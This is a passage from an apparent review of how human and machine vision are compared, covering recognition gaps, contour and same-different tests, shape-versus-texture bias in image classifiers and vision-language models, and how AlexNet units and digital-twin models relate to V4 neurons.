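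On Ullman's photographs, BagNet-33 had an average gap of 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability of the correct class fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. The gap was also large on photographs from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled images used to train most object classifiers. The gaps were this large even though Funke and colleagues compared each minimal crop with its best-recognised descendant, which tends to give a smaller gap than the worst-recognised one, which Ullman and colleagues had used.

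The evidence for this comparison is limited. The appendix to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports that the procedure found a minimal crop for the network in only three of the nine usable photographs, and in about 60 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On the rest, the network did not reach a probability of 0.5 even for the full image. The 0.14 also comes from Ullman's older models, so both the crops and the model differ between the two figures. Testing BagNet-33 on the human-chosen crops as well would isolate the effect of the crops.

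The sizes of the human and network gaps are also hard to compare, because the human gap is a difference between proportions of people and the network's is a difference between probabilities from a single network. Classifiers tend to be overconfident, which inflates the network's gap. With two classes, the probability of the correct one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the evidence for it. If one reduction changes x from 5 to −5, p falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a gap of 0.99. Dividing x by 5 changes none of the network's decisions, but p then falls only from 0.73 to 0.27, a gap of 0.46. Testing many separately trained networks and counting how many recognise each crop would be closer to what Ullman and colleagues did with people.

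The original conclusion still fails, because one machine with a sharp drop is enough to show that sharp drops are not peculiar to human vision. People and networks do need different details, but that is a smaller difference than the one originally claimed. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix had already run a reverse test in 2019, in which people showed only a small gap on crops selected by a network's performance. The reasoning applied to the machines would imply that people are missing features critical for recognition, which is absurd given how well they recognise objects. Later work treats a network's own minimal crops as an ordinary tool. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, for example, uses them to see which local configurations networks with different receptive fields depend on.

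### Closed and open contours

In the recognition-gap study, changing the images made the test fairer. The contour study, by contrast, started from the finding that people and a network both did well on the same kind of image.

People easily see whether a line closes on itself, and researchers think they do so partly by linking distant pieces of the line. Funke and colleagues drew images of 256 by 256 pixels, each with a closed or open main contour of three to nine straight segments. Around it were 10 to 25 distracting lines, made of one or two segments at least 32 pixels long. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 14,000 of these images, and it classified new ones with 99.95 per cent accuracy. Nineteen people saw two images for a tenth of a second each and correctly picked the one with the closed contour 88.4 per cent of the time.

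These two scores are not on the same scale, because comparing two images is easier than judging one. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed noise, 88.4 per cent in a two-alternative task corresponds to d′ = 1.69, and an unbiased observer with that d′ would judge about 80 per cent of single images correctly. The network also had no time limit and far more practice with these drawings, so its higher score is only weak evidence that it sees contours better.

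It matters more whether the network had learned what "closed" means. Funke and colleagues tested it on 15 variants of the drawings without further training, though they readjusted its decision threshold for each variant. It still performed well with curved contours up to a moderate size, with more edges, and with no distractors. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour, or when the curves were dashed. People were tested on only one variant, with white lines instead of black, and scored 90.5 per cent. The claim that they would manage all the others is therefore untested, though it is a safe expectation for most of them.

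BagNet-33 then provided a check on whether the task needs long-range vision. Although it sees only 33-pixel patches, it reached close to 90 per cent. Maps of its evidence showed that it relied on short segments with a free end, which fit inside one patch. In the training images only open contours had such segments, because the distracting lines were all longer. High accuracy on these drawings, even ResNet-50's 99.95 per cent, is therefore no proof of contour integration. When some distractors also had short segments, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 evidently used something else, though nobody knows what.

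### Same or different

The third case uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 visual puzzles that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. In each puzzle, the observer has to find the rule that separates two groups of simple images. Some rules are spatial, such as one shape lying inside another, and others depend on whether two shapes are the same. People need only a few examples to find the rule. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks of up to six layers on the puzzles and found that they learned the spatial rules but did badly on the same-different ones. On a parameterised version of the puzzles, the networks quickly ran into difficulty as the images got harder, whereas a version of the network with attention did not. They took this as a sign that same-different reasoning needs feedback, as in human attention, working memory or perceptual grouping.

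Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, on the same 23 puzzles. It exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on every one with 28,000 training images per puzzle, whereas Kim, Ricci and Serre had used a million. Feedback is therefore not necessary for these puzzles, though it may still help, as it did for the smaller networks.

With only 1,000 training images, the difference between the two kinds of puzzle reappeared, with accuracy falling more on the same-different puzzles. Starting from random weights instead of ImageNet training also hurt the same-different puzzles more than most of the spatial ones. People have a lifetime of visual experience before their first puzzle, and nobody has measured how many examples a visual system without that experience would need, so these results may not reflect the human advantage that the earlier study had looked for. The network's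 difficulty in generalising is better evidence of a difference between people and networks. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) describes a test collection in which people handle same-different judgements across ten drawing styles without training, while networks often struggle when the style changes between training and test.

### Performance and competence

All three cases involve a gap between what an observer can do and what a particular test reveals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes this gap using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a system's underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance, what the system does when asked to use it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, and an infant who drops a toy may know that it will fall but lack the motor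 control to hold it. Psychologists found evidence of the infant's knowledge with a test that needs no grip, in which infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. The first is to give the machine human limits. Elsayed and colleagues did this with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. When they designed the changes to work through a simulated retina, the changes became visible and misled people too, at least in brief exposures. The second is to give people the machine's limits. Networks confidently apply labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo" to some patterns that look like meaningless noise. Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the labels available to the networks, and people picked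 the network's label more often than chance would predict. The third, for when neither of these is practical, is to give each side its own version of the task, much as psychologists reward rats with water and students with course credit. Firestone's example is the recognition gap.

The danger is that a network's defender can put any failure down to performance, by saying that the images were unfamiliar, the response options were wrong, or the network misunderstood the task. Firestone answers that fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which strengthened the conclusion that chimpanzees lack human language.

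Firestone chose same-different judgements as the equivalent case for machines. He argued that neither human limits, restricted labels nor mismatched tasks could explain the failures found by Kim, Ricci and Serre. ResNet-50's success makes this a poor example. Firestone knew of that success and noted in passing that it relied on inefficient brute force, so his remaining claim is about efficient learning. But people's prior visual experience affects how efficiently they learn, and no one had equalised that experience between people and machines. The list of other possible explanations is never complete, so even a careful judgement that a difference is deep remains provisional.

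A stricter standard would accept an excuse for a network's failure only if it names a particular constraint and correctly predicts what happens when that constraint is removed. Removing the constraint also shouldn't supply the missing ability. The recognition-gap study meets this standard because the crops changed but the network's weights did not. Training a network on new images until it gives humanlike answers does not meet it. The result is useful evidence that the architecture can learn the behaviour, but not that the original network already had the capacity. Firestone treats retraining as an example of fair alignment, which extends "competence" from what a trained network can do to everything its architecture might learn.

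Researchers have since applied the distinction to tests of language models, as in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which extra task demands hid what a model could do.

### One object's shape in another's texture

The retraining example comes from the best-known dispute about how networks recognise objects. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, using 160 pictures for shapes and 48 for textures. They left 80 images out of the analysis because the shape and texture belonged to the same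 category.

People saw a fixation mark for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 and then a noise pattern for 200, which was meant to cut off slower processing. They clicked on one of 16 icons to answer. The result is a ratio,

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 96 per cent, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had one of 22 per cent. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on stylised photographs, whose textures no longer revealed the category, the networks switched to shape.

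For several years, many researchers took these numbers as evidence of a basic difference between human and artificial vision. But the ratio can be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20, although the first recognises almost nothing. The ratio also depends on how the experimenter reduces ImageNet's 1,000 categories to a few. Across the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested, 4 per cent of answers matched the shape and 21 per cent the texture when all categories were available. When the choice was restricted to the benchmark's categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, for the same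 images and networks.

### Shape in the layers, texture in the answers

A network that classifies the image as an elephant may still hold information about the cat's shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) decoded object shape from the layers of networks whose decisions followed texture, and Islam and colleagues (2021) also found shape information in the layers before the final classifier. An experimenter would conclude that these networks represent shape or that they ignore it, depending on whether the experiment only decoded the layers or only counted answers. The read-out argument applies here, since information that an outside decoder can extract need not affect what the network does. Hermann and colleagues also found that texture bias comes more from training than from architecture, and that blurring the training images or distorting their colours increased the use of shape.

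A toy network shows how both conclusions can hold at once. In this network, one group of units signals which animal the outline belongs to and another signals which animal the texture belongs to, each with strength 1. The final layer multiplies the outline signal by 0.3 and leaves the texture signal unchanged.

| Image | Score for cat | Score for elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1.3 | 0 | Cat |
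| Cat without its texture | 0.3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without its outline | 1 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat outline, elephant texture | 0.3 | 1 | Elephant |

A decoder that reads the outline units identifies the shape correctly every time, yet the network has a shape bias of zero on the conflict image. It also recognizes ordinary cats just as well when their texture is removed, so it doesn't need texture to recognize them. These three tests can give different results for the same network because they measure what information is present, which cue determines the network's choice when cues conflict, and which cue the network needs.

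### Removing a cue

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured the last of these. They first criticised the conflict images. The transferred texture often carries colours and pieces of outline with it. It also covers the background as well as the object, which favours any observer that adds up evidence over the whole picture. They also noted that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged uncertain viewers towards shape.

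In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They disturbed overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disturb local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images with the 2019 timing, but chose from an alphabetical grid of written category names and could also answer "not clear". The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each observer retained.

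| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, while ViT is a transformer, a design that lets distant parts of an image interact directly. CLIP also uses a transformer and comes closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the point about training because the architecture is the same in both.

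Comparing columns is riskier than comparing rows, because the manipulations differed in strength. Using standard image measures, Burgert and colleagues found that the texture filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18 per cent of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from shuffling, but shuffling was also a much stronger treatment, so it is unclear how the two losses would compare at equal strength. Within a column, every observer had the same treatment. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy and people lost 2 per cent, a tenfold difference. With 6-by-6 shuffling, the network lost 72 per cent and people lost 24 per cent, a threefold difference. Relative to people, this network therefore depends unusually on texture as well as on local shape, which is not what the study's title suggests.

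The manipulations also do more than remove a cue. Shuffling creates false edges between the pieces, and filtered photographs look unlike anything in the training set, so a network may fail on these images for reasons unrelated to shape or texture, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. This makes the starting accuracy of networks and people similar, but it leaves out pictures that people recognize easily and networks often misclassify.

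Their result weakens the idea that texture bias is a fixed property of convolutional networks. It doesn't overturn the 2019 observation, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape without relying on it otherwise, as the toy network does. The features a network relies on also depend on what it has to recognise. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, it relied much more on texture, and with medical images colour mattered more.

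### Images made of a single cue

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested whether people can see both cues in the 2019 images. They gave 88 participants 100 classification tasks on each of two image sets and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. This casts some doubt on the human shape bias of 96 per cent. If viewers often can't tell which object a texture comes from, they will answer with the shape even if they would otherwise prefer texture.

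The replacement set contains 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, by shape and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, by texture. Each image shows only the cue that identifies its category. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. To score a network, Kim, Lee and colleagues rank all its category outputs and average the reciprocal of the correct category's rank. First place earns 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Separate averages for shape and texture show how well the network uses each cue, which a ratio does not.

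On this measure, a standard ResNet-50 relies about equally on shape and texture. Its texture share is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The two benchmarks also disagree when the researchers progressively reduce the precision of a network's stored numbers, which makes it less accurate. On the conflict images, the network's shape bias rises, which makes it look more human, but the new scores show that it is getting worse at using both shape and texture.

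These images no longer contain a conflict, however, so the new benchmark's "preference" score measures relative skill at recognising shapes and textures. The figure of 0.49 depends on which ten categories represent each cue, and would change with harder textures or easier shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues also support their benchmark by showing that shape-oriented training raises its shape score, as they expected. This is a reasonable check, but it can't show that the expectation was right. Testing which cue determines the response when shape and texture disagree still requires a conflict experiment, with cues that people can recognise equally well on their own.

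### Vision-language models

Models that combine vision with language make it easier to study the difference between the information a model has available and the information it uses, because the experimenter can change the question while keeping the image the same. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested many such models on the 2019 images. In one task the model chose among the 16 categories, and in another it wrote a short caption. Among models that could do both, the average shape bias was 62 per cent for choices and 64 per cent for captions, far above the old ResNet-50's 22 per cent but far below the human figure. Most of the models also had a stronger shape bias than CLIP, the vision component that many of them contain, which scored about 60 per cent.

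Gavrikov and colleagues found that three models almost always assigned nearly all their confidence to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two options were the shape and texture categories only 18 per cent of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues infer that the vision component passes on both cues and the language component discards one. High confidence alone wouldn't prove this, for the same reason that BagNet-33's probabilities exaggerate its recognition gap.

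Their prompts are better evidence. By rewording the instruction, they raised the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49 to 72 per cent with little change in accuracy. The vision component receives only the image, so its output was the same in both cases and must have contained enough information for either answer. The change in answers also shows that the model's own later stages use this information, which decoding shape from a layer with an outside classifier can't establish.

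In a control experiment from 2019, participants told to name the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent. Gavrikov and colleagues see a parallel with how models respond to instructions, since neither people nor models could fully override their default. But if the textures were as hard to identify as the agreement scores suggest, that difficulty may explain part of people's shape bias.

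The models in this study, among them GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages describe systems several generations older than current ones. Newer measurements on vision components agree with the CLIP result of Burgert and colleagues. On the single-cue images, Kim, Lee and colleagues found a clear advantage for shape in every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 they tested, although the conflict images had shown no consistent preference in OpenCLIP.

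Experimenters can also ask a vision-language model a question that the 16-way choice did not allow. Firestone points out that one visitor to Michelangelo's *David* may say "man" and another "marble" even though both see the statue the same way. An experimenter could ask people and models to name both the object that matches an image's outline and the object that matches its surface. Someone who answers "cat" for the outline and "elephant" for the surface has recognised both cues, and only the order in which they come to mind could still count as a bias.

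## Recording from AlexNet with shapes first shown to monkeys

The dispute about shape and texture concerned the answers of whole networks. In 2018, Pospisil and colleagues had asked whether single units inside AlexNet respond to shape as single neurons in a monkey's brain do. They showed the network the same drawings that an earlier experiment had shown to monkeys, and described units and neurons with the same formula.

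### Area V4 and its test shapes

V4 is in the middle of the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that processes the shapes of objects. It provides one of the main inputs to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond to faces or parts of objects. Gratings work well for testing V1 neurons, but V4 has no equally obvious test pattern because its neurons respond to curves, textures, colours and combinations of these.

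In 2001, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor published recordings from V4 neurons in macaques viewing 51 simple closed shapes. They showed each shape at up to eight rotations (a circle needs only one), which gave 362 images. Each image appeared for half a second inside the neuron's receptive field, usually three to five times, while the monkey looked at a fixed point. Many neurons responded most strongly to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp point on the left.

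### A neuron described by one piece of outline

Pasupathy and Connor summarised this preference in the angular position and curvature (APC) model. The model divides an outline into elements and gives each element two numbers. Its curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point. Its angular position a is its direction from the centre of the shape, with 0° to the right, 90° at the top and 180° to the left. The predicted response to shape i is

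R_i = k · max over j of [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ],

where j runs over the elements of the outline. The neuron's preferred curvature and position are μ_c and μ_a, its tolerances around them are σ_c and σ_a, and k sets the overall scale. Each element scores the product of two Gaussian tuning curves, and only the highest score counts.

One well-fitted V4 neuron, a1301, has μ_c = 1.0, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 180° and σ_a = 23°, so it responds most to a sharp point on the left. We can predict its response to a made-up shape with a sharp point at the upper right (c = 1.0, a = 45°), a gentle bulge on the left (c = 0.4, a = 180°) and a dent at the bottom (c = −0.3, a = 270°). The bulge is in the ideal place, but its curvature is off by 0.6, so it scores exp(−0.6² / (2 × 0.39²)) = 0.31. The point has the ideal curvature but is 135° from the ideal place, so it scores almost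 zero, as does the dent. The predicted response is 0.31k. Rotating the shape anticlockwise changes this response.

| Rotation | Position of the point | Position of the bulge | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° | 180° | 0.31k |
| 45° | 90° | 225° | 0.05k |
| 90° | 135° | 270° | 0.15k |
| 135° | 180° | 315° | 1.00k |

Because the model takes the maximum, nothing else in the outline can lower the response, so the model cannot describe a feature that suppresses a neuron.

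### Fits in AlexNet and in V4

Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the 362 shapes in white on black, with the largest circle 32 pixels wide. They left the first layer out of the comparison because its receptive fields are too small for the shapes. In the other convolutional layers (Conv2 to Conv5) they recorded from the units at the centre of the image, and in the last three layers (FC6 to FC8) from every unit. About 13 per cent of AlexNet's distinct units did not respond to any shape. They excluded these, along with units whose responses fell outside the range of sparseness found in V4 neurons.

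For each remaining unit, they tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the responses. They refitted the data from 109 V4 neurons in the same way. Unit 113 in Conv2, which preferred a sharp point at the upper left, reached a correlation of 0.78. Unit 3591 in FC7, which preferred a shallow dent near the top, reached 0.77, and neuron a1301 reached 0.76.

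The median correlation in V4 was 0.48, so the model explained about 23 per cent of the variance in a typical neuron's average responses. The medians in AlexNet's layers were somewhat higher. However, unlike AlexNet's responses, a neuron's average over three to five presentations contains noise, which no model can predict. After the researchers corrected for this noise, the V4 median was higher than any layer's. The model also fit the best V4 neuron better than it fit any AlexNet unit, although there were far more units than neurons to choose from.

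Two controls support the result. When the researchers shuffled a unit's responses among the shapes, the fits became much worse, so the model can't fit just any set of responses. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the top of the range found in the trained network or in V4. The tuning therefore depends on training, even though AlexNet learned only to name objects in photographs, without information about their outlines. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 23 networks trained on different tasks to predict the responses of V4 neurons, and features learned for classifying images predicted them best. Selectivity for shape may develop in V4, too, because it helps with recognising things.

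A unit and a neuron can both fit the same formula well and still respond differently, so Pospisil and colleagues also looked for the single AlexNet unit that best predicted each V4 neuron. On held-out data, the curvature model did better for 56 neurons and an AlexNet unit for 53. Only 21 of these differences were statistically reliable, split 11 to 10. The curvature model and the AlexNet unit mostly explained the same part of the responses. The AlexNet unit has the advantage of working directly from pixels, while the curvature model can be used only after someone has measured the outline.

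### Moving the shape

V4 neurons largely keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. For this comparison, the researchers used recordings that El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy published in 2016, from 39 neurons tested with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions. In one neuron, moving the shapes by a sixth of the receptive field's width weakened the responses but hardly changed their pattern, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two positions.

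A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so units centred at different positions share the same shape preference. This does not guarantee that a single unit keeps its preference when the shapes move. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, unit 113 in Conv2 still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum strength, but the correlation with its responses at the centre was near zero, so it was responding strongly to different shapes.

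The researchers measured this translation invariance by

TI = Σ Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ SD(p_i)·SD(p_j),

where p_i is the list of responses to all shapes at position i and the sums run over all pairs of different positions. If three shapes evoke responses of 1, 2 and 3 at one position and 2, 4 and 6 at another, TI is 1, because only the overall strength has changed. If the responses at the second position are 2, 6 and 4, TI falls to 0.5.

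TI rose steadily through the network, and only the four deepest layers had medians close to or above that of V4. TI was lower in the untrained network than in the trained one, and the drop was even sharper than for the curvature fits. Unit 3591 in FC7 came closest to the ideal on both measures, with a TI of 0.91 and a curvature correlation of 0.77. The best V4 values were 0.97 and 0.80, but they came from separate studies, so no recorded neuron is known to have both.

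More invariance doesn't always make a model more like V4. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* points out that V4 neurons remain somewhat sensitive to a shape's position, while the units of HMAX, the older model of object recognition, do not. Yet HMAX reached a median correlation of 0.57 on test data, close to the 0.60 of a rival model that does represent position. So a model can fit responses to the standard shapes well and still differ from V4 in how it responds when a shape's position changes.

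### The same units and 50,000 photographs

Pospisil and colleagues could examine the network's units much more thoroughly than a recording session with a monkey allows. They took the ten most V4-like units in each layer from Conv2 to FC8 and searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that drove each unit most strongly and most weakly. They then traced the responses back through the network to see which features in the patches had produced them.

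The curvature label was misleading in Conv2. The unit that had seemed tuned to a sharp point at the upper left responded most strongly to lines of one orientation, and the pointed shapes had a long edge at that angle. Another Conv2 unit responded as strongly to the pattern on a bedspread or a chair cushion as to the boundary of an object.

The label fit units in the middle layers better. Unit 156 in Conv3 responded most to the broad lower edge of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, so Pospisil and colleagues named it the "downward-dog-paw" unit. Unit 144 in Conv5 preferred upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Because these are real object boundaries, they regard such units as good working models of V4 neurons. However, the paw unit's fitted parameters describe a moderate bulge at almost any position, and the model predicts 57 per cent of the full response even at the point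 directly opposite the preferred one. The photographs instead suggested a preference for the bottom edge of objects lighter than their background.

FC8 is the most revealing layer because each of its units stands for a known object category. The ten most V4-like units included those for red wolf, golf ball and ping-pong ball. The curvature model fitted the ping-pong ball unit with a correlation of 0.72, almost as high as for neuron a1301. A physiologist who had only the 362 shapes could reasonably describe this unit as tuned to gentle convexity. That would accurately summarize its responses to the shapes, but the unit was trained to signal ping-pong balls.

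The strength of the responses also suggested that the shapes were missing something. On average, the best photograph drove the V4-like units about twice as strongly as the best shape in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times as strongly in FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as strongly in FC8. Part of this difference is expected, since the best of 50,000 images will usually drive a unit more strongly than the best of 362. But from FC6 onwards, even 362 random photographs produced two to three times the range of responses that the shapes did.

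### How a perfect fit can give the wrong label

For example, suppose a unit's response is C + 4F, where C measures how well the outline matches a preferred curve and F measures how much fur is in the image, both from 0 to 1. The test shapes have no fur, so the response equals C and a curvature model fits it perfectly. Among photographs, a furry patch with the wrong outline gives a response of 4, while the ideal outline without fur gives 1. The best photograph has both and gives 5, five times the response to the best shape, which is similar to the ratio in FC6 and FC7. Repeating the same shapes would make the curvature label more precise but would not reveal that the unit mainly prefers fur.

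The same could be true of V4. Pospisil and colleagues ask whether neurons that seem to encode curvature also prefer the texture or colour of particular objects that matter to a monkey. Their own choice of stimuli had a similar but smaller effect. Many of the units they found preferred bright forms, and they assume that black shapes on white would have turned up more units that prefer dark ones. Until someone has varied the other properties, "tuned to convexity" is therefore best read as "tuned to convexity among white shapes on black". Testing whether the network relies on such a unit to name an object requires a separate experiment on its decisions.

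### What copying a recording experiment requires

Copying the stimuli was still useful despite these limits. If Pospisil and colleagues had shown AlexNet only photographs, they could have described its units but not compared them with the 2001 recordings. Because they used the same shapes and the same fit, they could say that a unit and a neuron have similar tuning. The photographs then gave them reason to doubt that the similarity went further.

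In the monkey experiment, the size of the shapes depended on the size of each neuron's receptive field. In AlexNet the shapes stayed the same size, so they filled much more of the field in Conv2 than in FC7. The researchers tried larger shapes and found little change. Because a unit's response can be negative, they also had to replace the mean firing rate with the square root of the summed squared responses when they measured receptive fields. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) had the same problem when it used gratings to test the 108 output features of networks trained to predict activity in mouse V1, and had to adapt its measures of orientation, phase and contrast tuning.

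Other researchers have copied experiments on later stages of the ventral stream. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared AlexNet and two deeper networks with IT neurons and human judgements, using abstract shapes instead of the photographs common in such studies. They reasoned that a realistic model of IT should also capture the selectivity for abstract shapes that decades of recordings have documented. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* applied the stimuli and analyses from four monkey experiments to a version of AlexNet trained to identify faces. The network reproduced the tuning of the anterior face areas in IT but not the middle ones. Copying several experiments is more informative than copying one, because a network that passes only one of the four tests might look like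 a model of the whole system if the other three were never run.

### Images made for V4 neurons

Since 2018, physiologists have found a way to search for a neuron's preferred image almost as freely as for an artificial unit's. They record neurons' responses to thousands of photographs and fit a network, often called a digital twin, that predicts each neuron's response to any new image. They can then run the search on the twin.

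In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,224 neurons from two monkeys. Their twin takes its features from a middle layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify images and adds a simple read-out for each neuron. They started with a noise image and adjusted it step by step to maximize a neuron's predicted response. The resulting images included curved strokes, fur, grids and patterns resembling eyes. When they repeated the process from different noise images, a neuron's preferred images tended to share both shape and texture. This supports the suspicion that curvature alone doesn't fully describe the tuning of many V4 neurons.

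The researchers tested 55 neurons in one monkey by showing it the synthesised images later the same day. The image synthesised for a neuron drove it more strongly than the seven best patches from 5,000 new photographs or the images made for other neurons. This is good evidence that the images contain something the neurons prefer, but it doesn't establish that they are the best possible images, because the search and its controls both relied on the twin.

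Willeke and colleagues also sorted the preferred images into 17 groups and noticed that several groups looked like the preferred images of units in InceptionV1, another object classifier. They connect this to the boundary-selective units in AlexNet. The comparison is weaker than the one from 2018 because it depends on how the images look. The twin also computes every neuron's response from a classifier's features, which could partly explain the resemblance. In the assessment it published with the study, the journal eLife likewise asked for more controls to test how the results depend on the choice of model.

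Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) answer part of this concern in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They passed preferred images from a similar V4 twin to a second model with a different architecture, trained from scratch on the recordings, and it also predicted very strong responses. Their main finding is that many V4 neurons have a second feature that pushes activity below its resting level. Of the 205 V4 neurons that their twin predicted well, 168 had responses graded enough to study suppression. In these neurons, an image's similarity to the most and least activating photographs explained 23 per cent of the variance in predicted responses, compared with 4 per cent for randomly chosen photographs. Replacing either extreme with a random image made the prediction worse. The curvature model cannot represent such a neuron, however many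 shapes the experimenter shows, because it takes a maximum that depends only on the best-matching element.

### One neuron, two families of images

Even a very large search covers only the kinds of image it can produce. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, searched with two image generators at once while recording from neurons in living monkeys. DeePSim produces textures without coherent objects, and BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. After each round, a search algorithm used the neurons' firing rates to choose the next images.

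At one site in posterior IT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the two images drove the site about equally. An experimenter with only BigGAN might have labelled the site as selective for birds. Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond to local features common to both images, such as the curved edge of the bird's neck. Their measurements suggest this too, but the overlap is small. Maps of the image regions that best explained the responses had a median correlation of 0.13 between the two images from the same site, and almost zero between images from different sites.

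The choice of generator also affected whether the search worked at all. In V4, firing rates rose reliably in 37 of 38 sessions with DeePSim but in only 20 with BigGAN. In posterior IT the two were almost equal, at 67 and 65 of 106 sessions. Wang and Ponce ran the same kind of search on units in artificial networks, and there DeePSim, the texture generator, produced stronger responses in every layer tested, including the one that outputs object categories. The networks differed in this way from the brain, where neurons in posterior IT no longer favoured the texture generator.

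### Labels written by a language model

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, automated the labelling. They used digital twins of 205 V4 neurons and 438 V1 neurons to rank 1.2 million photographs by each neuron's predicted response. A language model then described the 15 highest-ranked and 15 lowest-ranked photographs for each neuron and summarised what they had in common. For one V4 neuron, the summary was a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. An image generator made new pictures from the summary, and the researchers adjusted the pictures' position, size and rotation before testing them on the twin.

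For 96 per cent of the V4 neurons, the best new picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs. Random photographs adjusted in the same way did so for only 9 per cent. Lad and colleagues argue that experiments with hundreds or thousands of images can make a neuron seem uninterpretable because they miss the images that excite it most. They also found labels for the features that suppress neurons. These labels worked for 98 per cent of the V4 neurons with graded responses but only 57 per cent of those in V1, where the relevant features may be harder to put into words.

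The 95th percentile is a lenient standard, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it. The test also shows only that pictures matching the label drive the model neuron, not that pictures without the described feature fail to drive it. A neuron that responds to any glossy round object would therefore pass with the label "eye". The ping-pong ball unit in AlexNet would pass a similar test with the label "gentle convexity" if the comparison images were the 362 shapes. A stricter test would include buttons, marbles and wet pebbles alongside the eyes, and show them to the monkey as well as the twin.

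## What a unit's preferred image says about its role

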